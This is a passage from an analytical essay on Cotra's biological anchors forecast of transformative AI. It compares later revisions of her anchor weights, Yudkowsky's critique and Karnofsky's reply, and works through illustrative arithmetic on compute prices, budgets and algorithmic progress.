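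Dropping long horizons, evolution and "none of these", and scaling up the remaining weights, raises the probability from 48% to only 68%. Putting all the weight on short horizons gives 83%. Getting to 90% takes about half the weight on short horizons and half on the lifetime hypothesis, which Cotra considers unlikely. So besides changing the weights, Kokotajlo must also think that her curves are too wide or centred too high.

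### Hobbhahn's changes to the anchors

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, reworked the model in 2022 and got a median of 2036. He wrote that he had collected his disagreements with the model before seeing how they affected the median. He also published an "aggressive" version with a median around 2032, and in late 2023 he said this was now closer to his own view.

| Hypothesis | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
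|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |

He cut the evolution hypothesis because SGD is much more efficient than natural selection, and because developers can give a model human knowledge that evolution had to discover. He cut the genome hypothesis because he saw no plausible way to translate bytes of DNA into network parameters.

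Oddly, his best guess puts no more weight on the low-compute hypotheses than Cotra's does. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses add up to 35% in both, because he moves weight from the genome hypothesis to the other two. Only the aggressive version raises the total much, to 57%.

Hobbhahn's larger change to the anchors is in the size of the model. His best guess is that a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's FLOP per second, where Cotra assumed ten times the brain's. He argues that people, unlike machines, see little data and can't learn in parallel, and may need bigger brains to compensate. This change lowers F in Cotra's formula by 1.5 orders of magnitude and the whole training requirement by about 2.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 500. The rest of his shorter timeline comes from growth rates. Most of his revision makes the neural network anchors themselves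 need less compute, rather than moving weight to the anchors that already needed less.

Hobbhahn also thought the low-end cut was too severe. He thought a model like GPT-5, or a third version of DeepMind's general-purpose model Gato, could be transformative, though that wasn't his median expectation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but economic growth did not accelerate to the point where the world economy doubles every two or three years.

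### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Two years after finishing most of the work on the report, Cotra published new probabilities for transformative AI of about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had given 15% by 2036 and 50% by 2050. Going from 15% to 35% by 2036 multiplies the odds by about three, which means she judged what she had learned and thought since 2020 to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

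These are her personal probabilities, not the output of a rerun model. She gave seven reasons for the shift, roughly in order of importance.

| Reason | What it changes |
|---|---|
| A lower bar for transformative AI | The target, and with it model size and horizon length |
| Meta-learning may be unnecessary | Weights, towards short horizons |
| Scaled-up language models become an anchor of their own | Weights, and the list of hypotheses |
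| Investment speeds up research and spending | Growth rates |
| Deep learning kept scaling | Weight on "none of these", slightly |
| Some benchmarks fell faster than forecasters expected | No particular input |
| Computation was cheaper in 2020 than she had estimated | Starting price |

Cotra's first reason was a lower bar for what the AI must be able to do. In 2020 she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning research and engineering, so long as that made AI progress many times faster. In her simplified example, people would need ten years from some point to work out how to train an AI scientist, but only one year if they had AI developers that sped up the field tenfold. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them.

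This directly affects the weights, because Cotra had expected long horizons mainly because she thought meta-learning would be needed. She still thought it would take a lot of compute, having seen little evidence since 2020 of a way to do it with much less. Language models could pick up a translation task from two examples, but a bilingual person would also grasp it at once, so this is weak evidence that the models could learn a hard skill over many hours.

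Cotra came to think that the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently. Code suits inefficient learners unusually well because there is a great deal of it, both in public and inside companies. Most of the reasoning behind a program is also visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experiments behind it. Developers can also search through small changes to a network's design and test each one quickly. Cotra still expected efficient learners to arrive, but after short-horizon coding models had already sped up AI research a great deal.

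Commenters on her post questioned this step. One argued that small tweaks to architectures may run out before they lead to automated science, and that finding a learning algorithm much better than SGD looks like a far less well-defined search. Another said that computation limits frontier AI research more than labour does. On the two benchmarks that had moved fastest, the best results came from fairly simple methods and a lot of computation. If that is right, even a complete set of AI researchers might not speed up progress tenfold, and meeting the lower bar would not produce the transformation that justified lowering it.

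The language model anchor is a version of the short-horizon hypothesis that uses a horizon of about one second, the bottom of its range, instead of the 32-second midpoint. Cotra now gave significant weight to the computation needed to scale a language model up to roughly the size of a brain, because she thought any reinforcement learning afterwards would need far less data. With the central values of her 2020 formula, that is about 6.5e30 FLOP, compared with 2e32 at the midpoint.

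The only other reason for changing the weights is that deep learning could have stalled over those two years and didn't, which slightly raised her 80% confidence that scaling up existing methods would be enough. The price correction is unrelated to the anchors. It combines three errors, by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as many FLOP as she had assumed.

Some of Cotra's evidence pointed the other way. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into products people relied on. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result also implied that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters P, whereas she had used P^0.8. This change raises the estimated compute needed to train a model of a given size.

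Readers reasonably found this strange. Chinchilla reaches a given level of performance with less compute, and the old recipe is still available. Cotra's conclusion follows only if the model is kept roughly the size of a brain. But a brain can't easily get more data, because that would take a longer life or faster senses, so a smaller network trained on more data might match it. This is close to Hobbhahn's reason for shrinking the model, and I find it a better argument for lower compute requirements than most of the arguments about how to weight the anchors.

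Cotra called her new numbers volatile, and critics also questioned their shape, which implies an almost 4% chance of transformative AI each year between 2036 and 2040, then 1% a year in the 2040s. She replied that the spending boom couldn't last without transformative AI, so progress would slow once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. Her critics agreed that it would slow, but doubted that anyone could know it would happen around 2040. She also named biases in both directions. She might change her estimates too slowly, because large changes would make her earlier judgement look bad. But she might also move too far toward short timelines, because most people around her already believed in them and almost all the criticism she heard was that hers were too long.

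### Running the low-end cut again

Cotra started from AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP when she cut the low end of her distribution, and developers have since tried much larger training runs. As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published training estimate was about 5e26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4.

Better algorithms also made each FLOP more effective. Astral Codex Ten puts algorithmic progress at 200% a year, a threefold gain, compared with about 30% in Cotra's model. Five years of threefold progress is a factor of 243, so the Grok 4 run was equivalent to roughly 1e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, a million times AlphaStar's total.

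The table reruns the cut from there, as illustrative arithmetic and not a published result. It uses the bell curves described above, removes all probability below 1e29, keeps all of it above 1e33, and gradually raises the share kept between those two points, as Cotra did. It then multiplies each 2020 weight by the share of its curve that survives and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | 2020 weight | Share of curve that survives | New weight |
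|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 25% | 2% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 54% | 14% |
| Genome | 10% | 74% | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 81% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 95% | 18% |
| Evolution | 10% | 99% | 13% |
| None of these | 10% | 100% | 13% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses together fall from 25% to about 15%, and the probability that 1e35 FLOP is enough falls from 48% to 34%. Applying the report's own rule to five more years of evidence therefore moves the weights in the opposite direction from Kokotajlo and from Cotra's revision.

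The fall in the short-horizon weight doesn't depend much on the inputs. If algorithmic progress is 30% a year, Grok 4's training run equals only about 2e27 FLOP in 2020 terms, and the weight falls to 16%. Companies have released newer models since. If the largest run is now 5e27 FLOP (an assumed figure) and algorithmic progress has been threefold a year for six years, the weight falls to 11%.

There are decent reasons to think the rerun is too harsh on the cheaper anchors. Many companies could have paid for a training run like AlphaStar's, but only a few can afford one on the scale of Grok 4, and they have had time for only a few attempts, mostly with similar methods. A model could also be capable enough years before its effects show up in economic growth. Hobbhahn allowed up to four years for engineering, training and deployment. Cotra warned in 2020 that measured algorithmic progress probably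 overstates progress on a transformative task, because researchers can optimise directly for a benchmark but not for a task that nobody has yet trained a model to do.

### Why both moves can be right

A forecaster can accept both the cut and Cotra's reasons for favouring short horizons. Her reasons concern how plausible each hypothesis was before anyone tried large runs, while the cut reflects what those runs showed, and Bayes' rule combines the two. Hobbhahn's aggressive weights put 40% on short horizons. Applying the rerun cut to the same curves lowers that to 33%, which is still well above the 20% that Cotra started with.

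Putting less weight on the low-compute hypotheses also doesn't necessarily make the forecast date later, because the growth in effective compute that counts against them has brought developers closer to the other hypotheses. The medium-horizon median of 3e34 FLOP was more than eleven orders of magnitude above AlphaStar's training compute, and it is about five and a half above Grok 4's in 2020 terms.

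The lower bar complicates the comparison because it changes the event being tested for. The 2020 definition has clearly not been met, since the world economy is not growing at 20–30% a year. Cotra's 2022 bar, AI that makes AI research many times faster, is harder to check from outside because much of the evidence comes from the companies doing the research.

If that event hasn't happened either, its absence counts more heavily against the low-compute hypotheses, because an easier target should have needed less computation. If the lower bar moves every curve down by two orders of magnitude (again an assumed figure), the short-horizon curve keeps 38% of its probability after the rerun cut, compared with 54% under the original bar. Someone who adopts the lower bar to justify a shorter timeline must also judge past runs by it. Combining the 2022 requirements with the 2020 definition of success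 would make the low-compute anchors look worse than they are, because it would count a model that met the new bar as a failure.

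## The case against the list of hypotheses itself

Kokotajlo, Hobbhahn and Cotra disagreed about how to weight the anchors and how much computation each one implies, but they all thought the anchors were worth weighting. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, does not. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the amount of computation brains perform, or that evolution performed, is almost no guide to when people will build human-level AI. He thinks combining such estimates doesn't help because they all rest on the same mistake. The essay is a dialogue with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters and of Open Philanthropy, so his opponents' lines are his guesses at what they would say.

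### Earlier forecasts from biology

The oldest forecast in the essay is from 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Mind Children* that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second. He based the figure on the retina, the part of the brain whose computations researchers understood best. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and strong AI to arrive at the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

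Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things, and Moravec had a graph of only one. That one is computing power, which rises steadily and is easy to plot. The second is knowledge of how to build a mind, which also rises, but nobody has a good way to measure it. The third is how much computing power would be enough at each level of knowledge, which nobody knows. He compares this to a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even someone certain of the law couldn't date the disaster without knowing the current minimum.

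Around 2006, someone on the internet estimated that all the brains in evolutionary history had performed roughly 1e43 operations, and concluded that human-level AI was a long way off. This forecaster thought Moravec had mistakenly counted only the computation needed to run a brain and ignored the computation needed to design one. Yudkowsky sees Cotra's report as another correction of the same sort, which counts the computation needed to train a network instead of the computation used by evolution.

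Yudkowsky also points out that Moravec could hardly have counted training computation, because AI programs in 1988 mostly weren't trained. Programmers wrote a chess program, for example, and then ran it. As late as 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models, because there was no standard way to improve a single model by using far more computation. Yudkowsky expects forecasters in 2020 to have a similar blind spot. The first human-level AI might have a large component that isn't a neural network, in which case Cotra's parameter counts might not apply to it.

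Karnofsky answered within weeks, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He finds Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive, because his own median for transformative AI was about 2060 and most people in 1988 would have said that it was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. This is a fair defence of forecasting in general, but as Karnofsky says, it isn't an argument that Cotra's estimates are right.

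### Twenty watts

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. People don't forecast human-level AI from the date when a computer could draw 20 watts, because they know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky argues that brains and chips use computation just as differently, and that comparing their FLOP seems more sensible only because people know less about how each uses computation.

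He points out that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does at the speed of perception must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can do a billion steps one after another. It can imitate a thousand parallel operations by doing them in turn, but parallel hardware can't generally speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. He is therefore confident that a good enough designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations per second than a brain, but much less sure when anyone will know how.

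Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if the evidence for it looked like the evidence for one based on computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and start to succeed at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure available, and he thinks computation is a better one.

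That answers part of the objection. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held, which is good evidence that more computation makes AI better. But it doesn't show that the brain's total computation is the right place to look for a threshold. Cotra fills that gap by assuming that human designs trail natural ones by a roughly regular margin. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a defender of her method admitted that the support for this assumption was small and fragile, consisting of an eight-page document. The commenter wanted a clear rule for choosing what to measure, more pairs of natural and artificial objects, and the comparison repeated using the technology of 1950 or 2000.

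### What a missing hypothesis does to a mixture

In a mixture, the weights only affect the curves on the list. If developers reach transformative AI by a method that none of the curves describes, moving weight from one curve to another can't correct the forecast. Write u for the probability that this happens, F for the forecast from Cotra's list, and G for the unknown forecast under the new method:

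P = (1 − u) × F + u × G

Cotra's model gives about a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that none of the model's hypotheses is right. The listed hypotheses then contribute 33 percentage points to the overall probability, and the unlisted possibilities could add anywhere from 0 to 30 more, so the total could be anywhere from 33% to 63%. Better weights on the listed hypotheses would improve the 47% estimate, but the 30-point range would remain.

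Cotra's 10% for "none of these" covers only the high-compute side of her list. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply describes it as the chance that even 1e70 FLOP would not be enough with the ideas of 2020. That much compute might fail because blind search can't find the right architecture, or because developers lack the right data and training environments. Cotra assigns no matching share to a method nobody has thought of that needs much less compute.

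Cotra partly answers the objection that the list is incomplete, in a passage Karnofsky quotes. She treats each hypothesis as a range of difficulty that includes many unknown paths, and the path she describes for each is only an example. Read this way, the list is nearly complete, because one of the hypotheses covers almost any amount of computation between a human lifetime's and evolution's. But the model can still represent a method invented in 2032 only as algorithmic progress.

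Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's model gives too small a role to better methods. In his dialogue, the model assumes that they halve the computation required every two to three years. He argues that if the same had been true in the past, someone using only the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much computation as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat top professionals a decade later. He doesn't believe this, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

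Cotra also capped how far better algorithms could lower the compute requirement by 2100. As a commenter in the 2025 thread quotes her, the cap is about two orders of magnitude under the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, three under genome and medium-horizon, four under long-horizon and five under evolution. Yudkowsky estimates that the step from evolutionary search to gradient descent lowered it by about ten orders of magnitude.

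Those limits already look too low. At the threefold yearly gain that Astral Codex Ten reports, five years of progress adds up to 2.4 orders of magnitude, more than Cotra allowed the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses for the whole century. As she warned, the gain on a transformative task could be smaller. So Yudkowsky was right that the model left too little room for better methods, but researchers found the improvement within deep learning, while he expected them to move on to something else. Some critics think the reasoning models of 2024, which use much more computation to answer a question, were the kind of shift he meant. Alexander considers that change too small to count, and notes that it affected a quantity Cotra wasn't measuring.

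Yudkowsky also raises a problem with his own position. He claims that Cotra's estimate is predictably too high, but also that it isn't even a soft upper bound, since a brain-sized network trained with 2020 methods might stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. The Open Philanthropy he imagines asks him to choose. He admits that the objection has some justice, but says that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about dates. Separately, he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because researchers will keep looking for the cheapest and quickest route. In terms of the formula, he believes that u is large and that G is higher than F, but his only support for the claim about G is his own views about AI research.

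### Choosing inputs to fit an answer

Yudkowsky also suggests why the report arrived at 2050. The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts always put strong AI about 30 years away, and Cotra's median in 2020 was exactly 30 years away. When the imaginary Open Philanthropy mentions its estimate of algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky says he had been wondering which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had produced the expected figure so precisely.

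Platt's law is weak evidence for this. Karnofsky thought the trend in a collection of past forecasts would predict a timeline longer than 30 years for a report written in 2020. A commenter who fitted a line to the data agreed, but got a median of 25 years after dropping every prediction later than 2100. Cotra's own forecasts don't follow the law either. Under the law, her 2022 forecast would have been 2052, but it was 2040.

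The accusation came back in a thread in late 2025. A commenter recalled that Kokotajlo saw his argument for short timelines as building on Cotra's work and had put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the method can produce 2030 or 2050 equally well, its users should admit that "the intuition comes first and then you hunt around for parameters you like". The commenter compared the model to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Drake's original inputs implied anything from 1,000 to 100 million, but the commenter saw no error in the equation itself and thought the natural response was to correct the inputs. This is a reasonable defence of Cotra's formula, but it implies that readers can't use the formula to decide which date to believe until someone has settled the inputs on other grounds.

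Readers of Alexander's 2026 essay debated a more specific version of the charge. The essay attributes the late date mostly to one badly estimated input, the rate of algorithmic progress. One commenter suggested that "social pressures and vibes" might have largely settled the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit. As evidence, the commenter pointed to her 2022 revision, which moved in the same direction as opinion around her and which she had attributed more to thinking and conversation than to events.

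Alexander answered that looking into the matter had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had only one study of the speed of algorithmic progress to work from, so she had little freedom to choose a different number, and nearly everything else in the model was about right. Even if she had rounded that number up instead of down, he said, the date would still have been far too late. The reader replied that her 2022 post listed about five changes that shortened the timeline, and none of them simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have produced an earlier date. But the reader also worried that the hypothesis was very hard to falsify. Another commenter had often found that guessing at people's motives led to worse forecasts than looking at what they said and how their past claims had turned out.

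Cotra's account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, partly supports each side. She mentions a second study, which she chose not to examine in detail. Her sources together suggested that the computation needed for a fixed task halves every 13 to 36 months. She settled on 24 to 42 months and wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in that choice. But Alexander is right about the size of the effect. Even the 16 months in her main source would have meant a gain of about 68% a year, far below the 200% in his essay.

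In her 2022 revision, Cotra lowered the bar for transformative AI and moved weight to short horizons without much new data, which shows that she could have made different choices earlier. It doesn't show that she made the earlier ones in order to reach 2050. The reader acknowledged that she published the revision before ChatGPT, which changed public opinion far more. But by her own account, most people around her already expected transformative AI soon.

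This kind of fitting is unlikely in the weights, at least for the median, because Cotra's median hardly moved when she weighted all the hypotheses equally. Alexander adds that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so a forecast that kept only a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would give nearly the same date. The cancellation is almost exact, since the lifetime and evolution medians have exponents of 28 and 41, and the midpoint, 34.5, is the exponent of the medium-horizon median. This makes the median hard to shift by accident or on purpose, but if the hypotheses are in the wrong place, adding matching ones on either side only makes the wrong answer more stable.

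Hobbhahn's precaution of listing his disagreements first is a sensible guard against fitting. Yudkowsky would prefer that forecasters say "I don't know", but a commenter in the 2025 thread objected that he hadn't really done that. In 2017 Yudkowsky bet, not entirely seriously, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in 2022 he publicly doubted that a child conceived that December would live to see kindergarten. The commenter reckoned that Yudkowsky's implied forecast would prove more accurate than Cotra's if AI capable of replacing humanity arrived before 2037, and less accurate otherwise. The commenter put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at about 55%.

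### A bound instead of a date

Karnofsky's main reply to Yudkowsky is that Cotra assumed less than Yudkowsky thinks. She claimed that by the time developers could afford to build transformative AI by training an enormous network with the methods of 2020, somebody would plausibly have built it that way or found a cheaper way. She didn't claim that developers will actually use those methods. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he finds the method useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard. He treats its dates as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive.

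If the routes on Cotra's list stay open whatever else people invent, a new method can only bring the date forward, so G can't be lower than F. With u at 30%, the calculation with the missing hypothesis then gives a 47% to 63% probability of transformative AI by 2050, instead of 33% to 63%.

The argument assumes that the listed routes can work, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree about this. Yudkowsky thinks it "probably false" that a scaled-up GPT would reach human-level intelligence. Karnofsky thinks something not too far from GPT would be a strong contender, given enough computation and decades to come up with new ideas and training environments, and he calls his version of the claim "tentative and probably true". Models have kept improving well past GPT-3, which so far favours Karnofsky's view. But developers have also changed how they train them, so nobody has run quite the experiment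 Yudkowsky described.

Cotra was more cautious about calling the result a bound. She wrote that other possible paths should make her probabilities too low, but that other distortions made them too high, and she treated the output as a rough central estimate. She expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI for dates as early as 2025, because a lack of data, safety testing or regulation could delay a project that had enough computation. She expected it to understate the chance for dates as late as 2075, because somebody would probably have found a completely different path by then.

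The bounding defence treats a date near 2050 as a soft upper bound, which is compatible with a true median of 2030. Karnofsky agrees that the report gives no reason to change their minds to people who expect AI sooner for reasons unrelated to biology. The defence is useful mainly against the view that transformative AI is nowhere close and can be ignored. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the most reasonable central date needs a further argument.

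### Evolution as the upper limit

The evolution hypothesis should be the strongest part of the bound. Natural selection has no foresight and still produced human intelligence, so people with the same amount of computation should be able to do at least as well. Karnofsky relies on this argument when he answers Yudkowsky's claim that the 2006 figure of 1e43 is irrelevant. He would accept that the figure makes a poor median, but finds it hard to see how it could be irrelevant. In the comments, a defender of the report adds that even the evolution anchor implies about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

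Cotra's total of 1e41 FLOP for evolution covers only the animals' neurons. To rerun evolution, a developer would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in, including their bodies, food and predators. She assumed that training environments would take little compute compared with the model. That is reasonable if the environment is a body of text or an Atari game, but much less so for evolution, as she acknowledged. Critics can't say how much compute is missing, only that including it could raise the total by many orders of magnitude.

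Cotra's average ancestor, the nematode, performs only 1e4 FLOP per second. The Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, ran a few hundred thousand instructions per second. By this rough comparison, simulating a world as simple as an Atari game for each worm would take at least 30 times as much compute as simulating its neurons, unless many worms could share one world. Simulating soil, chemistry and soft bodies would take much more.

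A 2023 re-estimate checks the other half of the calculation, the computation done by neurons. Computation takes energy, so the energy available to animals limits how much their neurons can have done. Two versions of this argument give upper bounds of about 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, both somewhat below Cotra's figure. A third uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. That bound is much looser because real neurons use far more energy than the minimum. Yudkowsky estimates that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit.

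The table compares these corrections, using the defender's figure of 50% by 2100 for Cotra's total. As an illustration, it treats each total as the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude, as in the earlier calculations.

| Total cost of evolution | FLOP | Chance of being affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower energy bound, neurons only | 2e40 | 57% |
| Higher energy bound, neurons only | 6e40 | 52% |
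| Cotra's estimate, neurons only | 1e41 | 50% |
| World costs 1,000 times as much as the neurons | 1e44 | 23% |
| World costs a million times as much | 1e47 | 7% |

The energy bounds hardly matter, but counting the compute needed to simulate the environment could remove most of the probability that the evolution anchor assigns to transformative AI this century. This would change the overall forecast little, because the evolution hypothesis has a weight of only about 10%. Even the last row of the table lowers Cotra's 78% probability by 2100 by only about four points. It would, however, weaken the argument that evolution provides a safe upper limit on the compute required.

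Developers could avoid much of this computation by starting with animals that have large brains. A human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP per second, while a games console from 2020 performs about 1e13, so a detailed virtual world might add only about 1% to the computation needed to simulate a person. Kokotajlo's imagined Crystal Nights project uses a similar shortcut. But a developer who skips animals with small brains, such as worms, is no longer repeating what evolution did and has to assume that the later stages would work without the earlier ones.

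Evolution may also have been lucky. Intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own past, so Earth's history can't show how often the same amount of computation would fail to produce it. If success is rare, a developer might need to repeat the search many times.

1e41 FLOP is a reasonable estimate of the computation in animal brains, though it may be a little high, but it isn't an upper bound on the computation needed to repeat evolution. It is an upper bound for transformative AI only if developers can search so much more efficiently than natural selection did that the savings offset the computation needed to simulate the world and any bad luck. AlphaStar's comparatively tiny training run suggests that they can, but that is evidence about how well people design and train networks, which Yudkowsky says can't be determined from biology.

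## The case that growth rates matter more than the weights

Cotra's weights and Yudkowsky's complaint that her list of hypotheses is wrong both concern how many FLOP a transformative model requires. The forecast date also depends on trends in prices, budgets and algorithms. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. In a February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander largely agreed, though he disagreed about which trend mattered most.

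### From FLOP to a year

The largest training run affordable in a given year is the number of FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the largest budget. In Cotra's 2020 forecast, a dollar buys about 4e17 FLOP in 2025, and the price halves every 2.5 years. The 2025 figure agrees with others in her work. AlphaStar used 1e23 FLOP for $1 million, or 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which two halvings of the price raise to 4e17 by 2025. Hadshar gives Cotra's revised 2022 figure as 3.8e18. Dividing that by about 9.4, the combined factor of the three errors Cotra found in her original estimate, also gives 4e17.

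Cotra chose the 2.5-year halving as a compromise. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than before, and she thought the recent trend was probably more informative, but the faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips designed for deep learning, with a factor of two from using half as many bits per number and a factor of three from moving data more cheaply. She trusted her price forecasts only until about 2040, and in passages that Hadshar quotes, she calls them the estimates in her report most likely to be "knowably mistaken", because she had interviewed no hardware experts and read none of the industry's own forecasts.

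Cotra puts the largest training budget at $1 billion in 2025, which required spending to double about every six months from 2020. She based her 2040 budget on what a big company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a company might borrow another $100–500 billion for a project this lucrative. She settled on $100 billion for the final training run because it is only part of the project's cost.

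A budget that grows a hundredfold in 15 years doubles every 2.3 years. Cotra rounds this to two, while Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5, which Cotra confirmed when she reviewed the comparison. Cotra eventually caps the budget at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she assumes grows 3% a year. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years.

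The table applies these inputs, using Cotra's budgets for 2025 and 2040 and an American economy of $21 trillion in 2020. With these numbers, spending reaches the cap around 2045.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4e17 | $1 billion | 4e26 |
| 2030 | 1.6e18 | $4.6 billion | 7e27 |
| 2040 | 2.6e19 | $100 billion | 2.6e30 |
| 2050 | 4e20 | $510 billion | 2e32 |

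The compute used in the largest training run grows by about 80% a year between 2025 and 2040. Once spending reaches the cap, growth drops to about 36% a year, nearly all of it from falling prices.

### Algorithmic progress for each hypothesis

Cotra sets algorithmic progress separately for each hypothesis. Her reason, which Hadshar quotes, is that if a hypothesis already implies a very low compute requirement, it should also imply that lowering the requirement further will be hard. She therefore gives the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses the slowest progress and the least room for further reductions.

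| Hypothesis | Requirement halves every | Room to improve | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Largest run of 2050, in 2020 terms | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOM | 1e28 | 2e34 | 95% |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM | 1e31 | 2e34 | 78% |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOM | 3e33 | 2e35 | 67% |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM | 3e34 | 2e35 | 58% |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM | 1e38 | 2e36 | 34% |
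| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOM | 1e41 | 7e36 | 15% |

OOM stands for orders of magnitude. The first three columns of numbers are Cotra's. The last two are illustrative calculations that use the same bell curves as before and assume each hypothesis improves at its full rate until it reaches its limit. With Cotra's weights, the last column adds up to 51% by 2050, compared with about 46% in her model. The same calculation gives 11% by 2030, compared with her 8%, so it is a few points high but follows her curve.

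If the compute requirement halves every two years, algorithms improve by about 41% a year, and if it halves every 3.5 years, they improve by about 22%. At these rates, the short- and medium-horizon hypotheses have no room left for algorithmic improvement by about 2040, and the lifetime hypothesis has none by about 2043. Cotra's choice to make progress slow for all six hypotheses matters more than the choice to give them different rates, which has little effect on the early part of the curve. If all six improved at the two-year rate, the probability for 2030 would rise only from 11% to 13%.

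Cotra counts algorithmic gains from 2020, so the choice of base year matters. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays reader David Schneider-Joseph's point that most of Cotra's comparisons of machines with their natural counterparts would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

Cotra had conceded something close to this to Filan, but the concession affects the dates as well as the anchors. A forecaster who wrote the same report in 2000, with the same requirement and a halving every two years, would have credited algorithms with three orders of magnitude of progress by 2020, where Cotra credits none. One who wrote it in 2025 would count none of the gains made since 2020. Correcting the model with faster algorithmic progress therefore assumes that 2020 was the right year to start counting from.

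### Nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn on the trends

Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model was a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, will continue indefinitely. If computation keeps getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate animal evolution. On this view, the price trend already settles the conclusion, and the anchors add detail.

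Alexander replied that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating when AI will arrive if those assumptions hold. He also thinks transformative AI is on course to arrive before Moore's law fails, in which case the failure would matter little.

The arithmetic above partly supports each of them. From 2025 to 2050, falling prices add 3 orders of magnitude to the medium-horizon hypothesis's effective compute, larger budgets add 2.7, and better algorithms add about 2.3. Prices supply less than two-fifths of the total, so a reader who doubted Moore's law could still accept most of the growth up to 2050. After 2050, growth depends mostly on falling prices, because budgets grow only with GDP, which adds about 0.6 orders of magnitude by 2100, and algorithms have nearly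 reached the limit that Cotra sets. Nostalgebraist's criticism is therefore strongest for the late part of the curve, where the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses get most of their probability.

Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost as an aside, that Cotra's separate forecast for algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Cotra had written that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. Nostalgebraist praised her for saying so but objected to how she had divided her time. Alexander thinks this aside turned out to be more important than the argument about Moore's law.

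Hobbhahn objected that Cotra gave each growth rate a single value, where he would have used a distribution that can change over time. He concluded that the model was probably overconfident. Its uncertainty about dates comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the compute requirement, as if the growth rates were known.

Uncertainty about the growth rate is a bigger problem than uncertainty about the starting point, because the effect of the growth rate increases every year. Over ten years, algorithms gain about 1.1 orders of magnitude if they improve by 30% a year and 4.8 if they improve threefold a year. The difference of about 3.6 is as large as the gap between Cotra's short- and medium-horizon medians.

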